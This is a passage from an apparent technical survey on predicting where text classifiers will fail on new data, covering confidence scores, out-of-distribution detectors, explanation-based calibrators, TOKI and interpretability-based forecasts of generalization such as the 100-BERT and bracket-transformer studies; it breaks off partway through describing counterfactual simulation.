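Rules can also contribute to monitoring directly. De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare how often each rule fires, meaning that its conditions are met, in training and in operation. They learn a set of if-then rules from the training data, divide the data into batches, and record the share of each batch on which each rule fires. One of their measures of the distance between two batches is

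l₁ = Σ | hᵣ(batch 1) − hᵣ(batch 2) |,

where hᵣ is the share for rule r. The distances among training batches set a normal range. If a new batch's distances to most of the training batches fall outside that range, the system raises an alarm.

The same calculation would work for text. Suppose three phrase rules fire on 5%, 3% and 2% of the training reviews and on 1%, 3.5% and 6% of the reviews in a new batch. The distance is 4 + 0.5 + 4 = 8.5 percentage points. If training batches never differ by more than 1 point, the new batch is clearly different, and the differences for each rule show which phrases became more or less common.

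De Bernardi and colleagues tested the method on sensor data from aircraft engines, data on vehicles driving in convoy, and network traffic. The engine data allow a rough check against actual classifier failures. A classifier trained to predict faults on one set of engines missed 22% of them on new data from the same set. On three other sets it missed 27%, 99.86% and 99.88%. The method raised an alarm for all three, although the classifier did almost as well on the first as on the original set. The distances were smallest for that first set, which gave a hint that its alarm mattered least, but with only three sets this would happen a third of the time by chance.

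In *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, Basci, Greco and colleagues (2025) used firing rates to explain a known change in photographs. They trained a network to classify people as male or not male, leaving all pictures of men wearing earrings out of the training data. The network's accuracy was 89% on those pictures and 98% on ordinary ones. They extracted rules that matched about 90% of the network's predictions. "Wearing earrings" was part of the deciding rule for 19% of pictures in the ordinary mix of men and women and for all pictures of men with earrings, so it stood out as the likely cause of the lower accuracy.

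The same rules would have been a poor forecast of the network's accuracy. In the version printed in the paper, every rule that requires earrings predicts "not male". A developer who took the rules literally would have expected 0% accuracy on men with earrings, but the network got 89% of them right. The rules matched the network's predictions well on familiar pictures, where earrings and gender went together, but poorly on pictures where they did not. Basci and colleagues also assumed perfect information about which features each picture contains, and they list text as future work.

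Neither study covers text. A version for text could count how often phrases found by DISCO or UNMASK appear in new texts, which would take little compute. The counts would measure changes in coverage. By the accuracy formula, these changes limit how much a rule can matter but don't predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

### A number without a reason

A label-free estimate has two advantages over a list of rules. It covers errors from all causes, including ones that nobody has written a rule for, and it gives developers a number they can compare with a minimum accuracy for deployment and later check against labeled texts.

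An accuracy estimate of 75% doesn't show why the classifier would get the other 25% wrong. The classifier may be following a shortcut, and retraining on counter-examples could then help. Such retraining would help little if the new texts are hard even for people, or if their annotators follow different conventions. Domain distances, ATC and error predictors can each give the same estimate in all three cases.

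An ATC estimate is also harder to question because it comes without a reason. A person can check a rule against what they know about the new domain, but if an ATC estimate is too high because the classifier is confidently wrong, they can't tell from the estimate where to look for the problem.

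## Predicting errors on single inputs

To decide which new texts to check by hand, a developer needs a warning score for each one, not just an estimate that the classifier will get 75% of them right. The simplest score is based on the classifier's confidence. Other methods measure how unusual the text is or examine the words that led to the prediction.

### The confidence baseline

A classifier first computes a number z, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

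p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all labels. The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. The exponential grows quickly, so modest differences between logits produce near-certainty. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that these probabilities are misleading if taken literally. A handwritten-digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise. But wrong predictions usually had lower confidence than correct ones, so confidence could still rank predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel used confidence both to predict errors on familiar test data and to detect data from a different source. The table gives AUC values for their text classifiers.

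| Training data | Error rate on familiar texts | AUC, errors on familiar texts | New texts | AUC, new against familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | Product reviews | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroups | 7.3% | 0.89 | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 |
| 6 Reuters news topics | 2.5% | 0.89 | 2 other topics | 0.92 |
| 40 Reuters news topics | 7.6% | 0.91 | 12 other topics | 0.95 |

On IMDB, the classifier's confidence averaged 74% even when it was wrong. Flagging the least confident predictions was still much better than flagging at random. About 36% of the flagged reviews were errors, averaged over different alarm thresholds, compared with 12% for random flags.

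Detecting out-of-distribution texts is the same as detecting errors when the texts belong to unseen topics, because every label the classifier can give them is wrong. The two tasks differ for product reviews, which the classifier can still correctly label as positive or negative. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report how many product reviews the classifier got wrong, so their results don't show how well confidence predicts errors in a new domain.

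### Why unusual texts are often classified correctly

Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews is given "Our plumber was superb and the boiler works perfectly". Its nouns rarely occur in film reviews, but "superb" and "perfectly" are enough for the classifier to get the label right. "Handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" resembles the training data, but Madsen and colleagues' example classifier mislabelled it. A method that flags unusual texts would send the plumber review to a person and miss the error on the film review.

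Even perfect detection of new texts can therefore be a weak predictor of errors. Suppose half of the incoming texts are from a new domain, and the classifier gets 5% of the familiar texts and 10% of the new ones wrong. New texts make up 67% of the errors but also 49% of the correct predictions. A detector that gives every new text the same high score and every familiar text the same low one would have an AUC for errors of

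½ + ½(0.67 − 0.49) = 0.59.

Within the new domain its AUC would be 0.5, because it can't distinguish one new text from another.

Density methods score how improbable a text is given the training data, usually with a language model. Arora and colleagues, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, explain why such methods notice different things from confidence. They divide a text into background features b, such as the topic, which are equally common under every label, and semantic features s, which are tied to the label. By Bayes' rule,

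p(y | b, s) ∝ p(b) p(s | y) p(y).

The factor p(b) is the same for every label y, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. An unfamiliar topic therefore does not change an ideal classifier's confidence, whereas a density method's score depends on both kinds of feature.

Their results mostly fit this account. The table covers their tests on unseen classes and on NLI. The AUC values measure how well each method separated new texts from familiar ones.

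| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | AUC, language model | AUC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 news categories → 36 others | All predictions wrong | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| 4 Wikipedia categories → 10 others | All predictions wrong | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| SNLI → RTE | 22.6 | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 12.2 | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| MNLI → RTE | 8.3 | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 4.4 | 0.757 | 0.561 |
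| RTE → MNLI | −2.2 | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| RTE → SNLI | −6.9 | 0.812 | 0.451 |

Confidence was better at detecting unseen classes, and the language model was better on five of the six NLI dataset pairs. However, ranking the six pairs by their confidence detection scores gives nearly the same order as ranking them by lost accuracy (ρ = 0.94). The correlation is much weaker for the language model's scores (ρ = 0.43). Confidence seems to fail as a detector of new text partly because the classifier is still right, and justifiably confident, about much of that text. This comparison is between whole datasets, so it doesn't show that confidence can identify the individual examples the classifier gets wrong.

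Both methods can also miss texts designed to cause errors. When people made small edits to IMDB reviews to reverse their sentiment, the language model separated the edited reviews from the originals with an AUC of only 0.535, compared with 0.637 for confidence. On MNLI-style pairs made by swapping a word in one sentence for its opposite, the language model's AUC was 0.045. It rated nearly all of these pairs as more typical than real MNLI pairs, because the second sentence repeats most of the first and repetition makes text easy to predict.

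Later detectors are better at recognizing new text. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) compared eight methods on RoBERTa classifiers. The two best were KNN, which measures how far a text's embedding is from the nearest training embeddings, and ViM, which combines the embedding with the logits. For a classifier trained on IMDB, the AUC for separating Yelp reviews from IMDB reviews was 0.975 with KNN, 0.984 with ViM and 0.760 with confidence. Three other methods beat confidence only when the new texts belonged to unseen classes. Even KNN reached only 0.676 on news headlines made of randomly shuffled words from the training categories.

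Baran and colleagues recommend sending the detected texts to a human expert, but they did not measure how many of those texts the classifier got wrong. Arora and colleagues found that a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB classified 95.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, almost the same accuracy as on IMDB. If the classifier in the benchmark was similar, a good detector would have sent an expert about 20 correctly classified Yelp reviews for every misclassified one.

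Recent work on images supports treating finding errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), the distance between an image's features and the training data was worse than confidence at ranking errors, and adding it to confidence made error detection worse. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) says confidence is still a strong baseline for finding errors, while distance scores are aimed more at unfamiliar inputs.

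### Confident errors in AI-text detection

A classifier's confidence is a poor warning of errors when it is nearly always high. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for this task, and it matched or beat most of the specialized detectors they compared it with when the test data resembled the training data. They then tested it on new topics using MAGE, which has 437,000 texts from ten domains, including texts by 27 language models. In each of ten rounds, they trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth. The labels and the set of language models stayed the same, so the main change was in topic and style.

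The ten rounds covered 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts in total. For 99.4% of them, the detector put the probability that the text was machine-written at either at most 5% or at least 95%. Only 69% of these near-certain predictions were right. The detector gave 3,019 of the human texts (60.4%) at least a 95% probability of being machine-written.

These figures imply that the usual safeguard, having a person check low-confidence predictions, would have missed almost all the errors. Checking every prediction below 95% confidence would have meant reviewing about 60 texts and leaving roughly 3,100 errors in place. Nearly all of those errors were human texts labeled as machine-written. Near-certain "machine" predictions were wrong about 38% of the time, while near-certain "human" predictions were almost always right, so the predicted label was a better warning of error than the confidence.

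The average AUC for separating human from machine texts was still 0.934, which looks much better because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If human texts tend to score 0.97 and machine texts 0.999, the scores rank the texts well, but a detector with any threshold below 0.97 labels both groups as machine-written. Shen and colleagues therefore also measured the share of machine texts the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag only 1% of human texts. This share was 80.1% on familiar domains and 58.8% on unseen ones. It ranged from 27.4% on news articles to 86.6% on posts from a debate forum.

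The 58.8% figure also depends on having the right threshold for the new domain. A developer could set it using texts known to be human-written, such as those from before language models were common, but a threshold carried over from the old domains may falsely flag far more human texts. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, would not help much because it divides all logits by the same constant, which lowers the confidence but never changes which label is most likely.

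Changing the dataset as well as the topic can widen the gap between the two measures. A detector trained on a second dataset, MIRAGE, had an AUC of 0.920 on academic texts from a third dataset, but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written ones at the 1% level.

Shen and colleagues trained a second version of the detector that adapts to a new domain from twenty labeled texts, ten human and ten machine. Combining its predictions with the original detector's raised the share of machine texts caught on unseen MAGE domains from 58.8% to 69.0%. The researchers did not identify which words or stylistic features led the detector to label human texts as machine-written, so it is unclear whether a rule learned from the training data could have predicted these errors.

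*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), a broader comparison of warning scores, also found that the scores became less reliable when text classifiers moved to a new domain or language. The scores that did best on familiar text were not always best on new text. Monte Carlo dropout remained more reliable than ordinary confidence. It runs the classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off, and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty.

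A model's predictions during training might also warn of errors. Adila and Kang (2021), in *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, recorded the probability that an NLI model gave to the correct label after each pass through the training data. They trained on MNLI and also tested on WNLI, whose hypotheses repeat the premise with a pronoun replaced by a name or noun. For WNLI pairs labeled entailment, this probability became increasingly correlated with word overlap, which suggests that the model relied on the overlap rule more on the new data. But the model also tended to keep misclassifying WNLI pairs that the rule gets right, the opposite of what following the rule would produce. Adila and Kang call the evidence preliminary. Their measure also can't serve as a warning, because calculating it requires the correct labels.

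### Predicting errors from explanations

An explanation might reveal an error that the model's confidence does not, for example when the model gives "entailment" a high probability only because the two sentences share words. Ye and Durrett (2021) tested this idea in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* by training a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the original model's answer was right. The method requires access to the original model's outputs but not its internals.

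It begins by scoring the importance of every word with LIME or a similar method called SHAP. Each word also gets properties, such as its part of speech, whether it belongs to the premise or the hypothesis, and whether it appears in both. For each property v, the calibrator receives the total importance of the words that have it:

F(v) = Σ φᵢ, over all words i with property v,

where φᵢ is the importance of word i. If three overlapping words score 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and one other word scores −0.10, then the feature for overlap is 0.50 and the feature for non-overlap is −0.10. The calibrator can learn from labeled examples that a high value for overlap often accompanies an error. In effect, this turns the lexical overlap rule into a warning about a single pair, without anyone having to decide in advance how serious the warning is.

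Ye and Durrett trained a RoBERTa model on MNLI, then used it to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC). Its accuracy was only about 50% on QNLI and 57% on MRPC. They trained each calibrator on 500 labeled examples from the new task and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each calibrator correctly judged whether the model's answer was right or wrong, and its AUC for the same judgment.

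| Information used | QNLI, accuracy | QNLI, AUC | MRPC, accuracy | MRPC, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 50.5% | 0.412 | 57.0% | 0.500 |
| Probabilities of all three labels | 56.7% | 0.595 | 71.5% | 0.779 |
| Text properties, no explanations | 74.0% | 0.820 | 71.8% | 0.793 |
| Text properties with LIME | 75.0% | 0.826 | 73.6% | 0.810 |
| Text properties with SHAP | 74.2% | 0.819 | 73.5% | 0.807 |

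The model's confidence did not help predict its errors on MRPC, and it was worse than chance on QNLI, where the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The calibrator with LIME was 24.5 points more accurate than confidence on QNLI and 16.6 points more accurate on MRPC, but the explanations account for only 1.0 and 1.8 points of those gains. The rest came from the labeled examples and simple properties of the text, which the calibrator could use without knowing which words influenced the model.

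These results are also weaker evidence about warnings than they seem. QNLI and MRPC each have two labels, so anyone who knows that an answer is wrong also knows the right one. A calibrator for such a task is effectively a new classifier trained on 500 examples. Fine-tuning the original model on the same 500 examples gave 80.7% accuracy on QNLI and 79.1% on MRPC, higher than any calibrator achieved. A calibrator therefore makes the most sense when the developer can't retrain the model, as with many commercial services.

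Explanations helped more in a question-answering test where each passage contained an added misleading sentence. The model answered only the 25% of questions with the lowest warning scores. Its average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, was 72.4 using confidence, 82.9 using text properties and 92.3 using LIME. On two question sets without such added sentences, LIME improved on text properties by only 1.2 and 2.2 points. As with HANS, the clearest success came on texts designed to target a known weakness.

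A calibrator trained on one of the two ordinary question sets still predicted errors on the other better than confidence did, so some of what it had learned transferred to a new domain. Ye and Durrett found no such transfer between the NLI tasks, so developers will probably need to label a few hundred texts from each new domain. *CATfOOD* (2023) extends the method with explanations based on gradients and attention, and gives the calibrator information about the meaning of the important words instead of only their grammatical category.

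### Checking whether the important words fit the label

TOKI needs no labels from the new domain. Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, designed it to check whether the words behind a prediction are related to the predicted label. In their example, a BERT classifier correctly labeled a book review as negative with 99.9% confidence. According to LIME, the most important words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Removing some of these words changed the prediction to positive. When the researchers included "back", "through" and "anything" in a positive review of a garage door part, the classifier labeled it negative with 92.8% confidence.

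TOKI first builds a list of keywords for each label:

1. It explains the classifier's correct predictions on training texts and collects the important words for each label.
2. It groups these words by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. It keeps the groups whose average embedding is close to that of the label's name, so a group around "worst" and "stupid" might be kept for "negative".

For a new prediction, TOKI matches each important word to the most similar word in the collection. The word counts as related to the label if its match is a keyword. Six embedding methods vote on which words are related. TOKI then classifies the prediction as trustworthy if the total importance of the related words is at least as large as that of the unrelated words.

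The researchers compared TOKI's verdicts with human judgments of about 8,000 predictions. Their baseline labeled a prediction trustworthy if the classifier's confidence was at least 90%. The table adds a simpler baseline that always answers "trustworthy", with results calculated from the number of predictions in each group.

| Data | Always "trustworthy" | Confidence | TOKI with LIME | Untrustworthy predictions TOKI caught |
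|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 86.9% | 77.1% | 93.0% | 63.8% |
| Posts about mental health | 62.0% | 61.5% | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Hate speech | 90.8% | 64.0% | 93.3% | 66.1% |
| Software issue reports | 98.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 68.9% |
| Six other datasets | 92.2% | 86.1% | 92.2% | 73.7% |

TOKI beat confidence on all five groups. The abstract reports a 142% improvement in accuracy, but the largest relative improvement in these results is 46%, on hate speech. Always answering "trustworthy", which would never flag an error, did as well as TOKI on one group and better on another. On the software reports, TOKI flagged about 31 of the 45 untrustworthy predictions, but also about 81 trustworthy ones.

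The more serious limitation is that all of these predictions were correct. Nguyen Tung and colleagues excluded wrong predictions because they wanted to distinguish correct predictions made for good reasons from those made for bad ones. The human judgments were also about whether the reasons looked plausible, and some came from comparing the words important to the model with words that people had marked. TOKI's accuracy therefore measures how well it agrees with people about reasons, and can't show whether its warnings predict errors.

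The researchers used TOKI's word lists to make classifiers fail. They replaced words in test texts with similar words that, according to the lists, should weaken the correct prediction or strengthen a wrong one. On Amazon reviews, this changed 36.2% of the predictions they attacked, compared with 18.7% for an existing attack method. The lists evidently contain information about the classifiers' weaknesses. But the researchers chose the words to cause errors, and they did not report whether predictions that TOKI had labeled untrustworthy were easier to change than the others.

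A direct test would run TOKI on labeled texts from another source and compare the error rates of accepted and rejected predictions at each level of confidence. A word's relatedness to the label could be misleading in such a test. For example, "unpredictable" might well count as related to "positive" in a film-review classifier, and TOKI would then accept the prediction when the classifier wrongly labels a car review positive because of that word. TOKI is also slow with LIME, taking more than two minutes per prediction on the hate-speech data, while confidence requires no extra computation.

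### Explanation quality in a new domain

Warnings based on explanations depend on the explanations being faithful in the new domain. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, examined two common measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the predicted label falls when the most important words are removed. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.30, for example, the drop is 0.60. Sufficiency is how well the probability holds up when only those words are kept. They rescaled both measures to account for the model's prediction on an empty input.

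One study fine-tuned BERT on six sets of reviews and tested each model on its own domain and two others. The classifier's F1 score fell in all 12 transfers, but comprehensiveness, a measure of how faithful an explanation is, rose in seven of them with the best explanation method. The researchers had expected explanations to become less faithful as predictions became less accurate. For the model trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, F1 fell from 90.1 to 84.3 while comprehensiveness rose from 0.39 to 0.54.

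Comprehensiveness can rise in a new domain without explanations becoming more faithful. It rose in 10 of the 12 transfers even for randomly chosen words, possibly because the model's predictions change more easily in a new domain when any words are removed. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting an explanation method only to the extent that it beats random words on the same texts. When they trained a model on reviews of musical instruments and tested it on grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27, higher than plain attention scores (0.22) and DeepLift (0.25), a method based on the network's internal activity. Attention multiplied by its gradient scored 0.51 and beat random words in every transfer.

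The researchers also trained new classifiers on only the words that each method had selected. If the faithfulness measures were reliable, methods with higher scores should have led to better classifiers. The correlation between sufficiency and the new classifiers' F1 ranged from −0.67 (Yelp to SST-2) to 0.92 (IMDB to Yelp). Each comparison included only five explanation methods, so these correlations are very uncertain, and few were statistically significant.

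A high faithfulness score in a new domain does not show that the classifier works there. An explanation can be perfectly faithful even when the prediction is wrong, because it can correctly show that the model followed a shortcut. Ye and Durrett's calibrators learn from labeled target texts which explanations accompany errors, but a developer without such labels has to judge which explanations signal errors without that help.

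## Predicting generalization from the inside of the model

Two classifiers trained on the same data can make almost the same predictions on text similar to that data, yet fail in different ways on new kinds of text. Rules mined from the training data may reveal little about this difference. Some researchers have therefore examined the network's weights and activations for signs of which rule it will follow on unseen data.

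### One hundred BERTs with the same training data

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much such classifiers differ. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

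They differed far more on HANS, the test set built to expose the lexical overlap rule. The table covers only pairs where the rule, or one of its two narrower versions, gives the wrong answer. The last two rows are templates within the overlap group.

| HANS pairs where the rule is wrong | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
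| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The training data and model design alone determined some of these outcomes. Every model failed on passives and on subsequence pairs, so a developer could have warned about both without examining a particular model. But the models varied on pairs with swapped subjects and objects. Some never got such a pair right, while the best was right on two-thirds of them. A warning based only on the training data would be the same for all 100 models. Even someone who knew the average score on the overlap pairs would be off by about 12 points when predicting a typical model's score.

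DISCO also uses each model's predictions on the training texts. Those predictions probably wouldn't help much here, because fine-tuned models tend to agree even more on their training texts than on a development set.

On smaller datasets, the random choices in training also affect accuracy on familiar data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) repeated fine-tuning with five random seeds, which determine these choices. On a version of RTE, accuracy had a variance of 18.2, or a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A developer would notice this variation in an ordinary test, but not the variation in HANS scores.

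### Barriers between models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a partial explanation in the weights of the same 100 models. One can treat all the weights of a network as a single point θ, and its loss L(θ) as the height of a landscape at that point. Mixing the weights of models A and B in different proportions α traces a straight line between the two points. The barrier between them is the most that the loss rises above what one would expect from the two ends:

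barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ].

If both models have a loss of 0.4 and an even mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3. The researchers used a stricter version, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. They calculated it for every pair of models using MNLI data, then grouped models with low barriers between them.

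This produced two clusters, which the researchers describe as separate basins in the landscape. The 88 models in the larger cluster averaged 30.1% on the overlap pairs where the rule is wrong. The 12 in the smaller one averaged 9.6%, and none scored above about 16%. On MNLI itself, the two averages were close, at 84.4% and 83.9%. The approach also worked using only the loss on the training data, so it doesn't require a validation set.

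The reported averages and standard deviations imply that a model's cluster explains only about 29% of the variance in HANS scores, because scores in the larger cluster vary widely. A model's distance from the two cluster centers is a better predictor, with a correlation of at least 0.65 with the HANS score. The researchers also needed HANS to tell which cluster was worse, since the landscape doesn't show this, and the answer depends on the test. Models that did better on the overlap pairs tended to do worse on the constituent pairs, apparently because they had learned enough syntax to be misled by it.

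The method also takes a lot of computation and may not apply to other models. Comparing all pairs of 100 models took 114 hours on a GPU. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters in RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. They found two clusters in BERT models trained on the Quora question pairs, but these differed by only 1.2 points of F1 on a test with reordered words, and the ordinary validation score separated them better.

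In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found where in the network models with good and bad overlap scores differ. They took the ten models with the best scores and the ten with the worst, and built hybrids from the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of another. Switching models in the early layers caused almost no drop in MNLI accuracy. Switching in roughly the last quarter of the layers caused a large drop if the two models came from different groups, but almost none if they came from the same group. The difference between the groups could therefore be detected with ordinary MNLI data.

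Forecasting generalization would require sorting models without knowing their HANS scores. Brown and colleagues did not attempt this, and they left out the 80 models in the middle, which would be the hardest to sort.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did make such forecasts, using an artificial task in which they knew exactly which rules a model could learn. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit all of the training data:

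- Counting: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The second condition of the nesting rule means that no bracket closes before it opens. The researchers chose only training strings on which the rules agree, and kept the strings on which the rules disagree for the OOD test.

| String | Counting | Nesting | Used in |
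|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `((()` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | OOD test only |

Each model was trained on 200,000 different strings, five times each, and reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy by the nesting rule, so a model that always follows that rule scores 100% and one that always counts scores 0%. A score of 0% is not a failure in the usual sense, because counting is also consistent with the training data.

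The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. For each combination, the researchers trained 15 models with different random seeds. Sixty-six of the 270 models always followed the counting rule, and 61 of these had one layer. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule. Of the deeper models, 28 scored at least 90% on the OOD test, but only three scored 100%. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could change a model's score by more than 90 points.

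### Predicting the rule from attention

An attention head gives each earlier symbol a weight when it gathers information for the current position. The models output their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights that each head assigned from that marker. In `())(`, the running count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0, and the third position is a violation because the count is negative there.

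An attention head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its weights on the violations from its weights on all the other brackets, whichever group gets the higher weights. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. Incorrect training strings also contain violations, so the researchers could identify hierarchical heads without any OOD data.

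They then predicted that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the OOD test. Of all the models that scored above 50%, 68% had the head. Finding the head was therefore a reliable sign of nesting, but its absence was much weaker evidence of counting.

These percentages describe the same models in which the researchers had studied the pattern. An appendix reports three sets of predictions for held-out models. The first uses the hierarchical-head rule. The second uses simple attention statistics that require no knowledge of nesting, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The third uses only the model's depth, number of heads and weight decay. The table gives the AUROC for separating nesting models from the rest.

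| Information used | Random held-out models | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random split, a developer would have made better predictions by looking at the settings and ignoring the attention patterns. That split is fairly easy because a third of the models have one layer, and none of those learned to nest.

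The other column is closer to the problem of the 100 BERTs. In each of these tests, all 30 held-out models had the same depth and weight decay, so their settings differed only in the number of heads, which had no significant effect. Predictions from the settings were therefore almost certain to have an AUROC near 0.5. The useful result is the AUROC of 0.73 for hierarchical heads, which shows that attention on familiar data carries some information about how otherwise similar models will differ on new data. A developer using it to choose between two such models would still pick wrongly about a quarter of the time.

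### Forming questions in English

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different outputs for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary belongs to the relative clause. The training data contained only sentences for which both rules give the same output.

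All 79 models had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. All had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. The researchers looked in the first three layers for an attention head that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the question began, in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the models.

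Of the 59 models with the head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on the OOD sentences, and 85% of all the models that did so had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule. Predicting from whether a model had the head was right about 72% of the time, only slightly better than the 67% from predicting that every model would follow the rule. The head does have some predictive value, with an AUROC of 0.76 in cross-validation.

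### Predictive patterns that work against the rule

Hierarchical heads may carry out the nesting rule, which would explain the bracket results. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation (disabling part of a network and observing what changes). They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier symbols, which erases any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the network intact.

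The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to the violations. Models with these heads nested less after ablation, as expected if the heads help carry out the rule. Sign-matching heads give more weight to violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. Models with these heads tended to nest more after ablation. Sign-matching heads were therefore correlated with nesting across the population, but apparently reduced it within each model. Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

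The forecasts used heads that tracked violations on familiar strings, but the surprising ablation result concerns heads identified by their behavior on OOD strings. The two groups overlap but differ, because a quarter of the sign-matching heads found on familiar data switched to favoring violations on OOD data. When the researchers instead grouped heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting, so the attention patterns that a developer could see in advance did not generally suppress the rule. The surprising result still shows that a pattern can accompany a rule without supporting it. In the question-formation models, disabling the heads that predicted the rule changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

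The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed OOD accuracy substantially, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. A head that can be disabled without changing accuracy on the usual test set may therefore still matter on new data. DISCO's causality check may have a similar limitation, because it builds its test inputs from pieces of training text.

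### A heuristic that appears only on new data

Eighteen of the bracket models followed neither rule on the OOD test. They output "true" if the first symbol was an opening bracket and "false" if it was a closing one. About 55% of the OOD strings began with a closing bracket, so these models scored about 55%. All 18 were among the 30 models trained with one layer and no weight decay.

These models can't have followed this heuristic on familiar data, where they scored at least 99%. The heuristic labels every true training string correctly but only half of the false ones, so its accuracy would be 75%. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training. Other one-layer models often passed through a phase with the same OOD accuracy before settling on the counting rule. On this account, the network later learned to suppress the heuristic on familiar strings, and weight decay removed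 it altogether in models trained with it.

Li and colleagues did not run a rule-mining method on these models, but we can infer what it would find. Two thirds of the training strings that start with an opening bracket are true, and a model with nearly perfect accuracy reproduces that share whether or not it contains the heuristic. A method that mines rules from predictions on the training data would therefore report the same association for the 18 models as for models that count correctly, and could not identify the ones that will fall back on the first symbol. Lowering the method's thresholds would not help, because the predictions don't differ.

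Researchers do not know how common such hidden heuristics are in text classifiers. The 18 models had about 53,000 parameters each and were trained in an unusual way. If larger models have them, developers would need to test on inputs unlike the training data or examine the network itself.

### Checking for a known mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a given model would answer a particular input correctly. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still uses a mechanism known to produce correct answers on familiar inputs. They tested it mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

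For example, one of their tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "Kate and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". The answer is "Kate".

1. The researchers write down an algorithm for the task. Here the model has to work out whether the answer is the first or the second of the two names, then output the name in that position. The position is the key variable.
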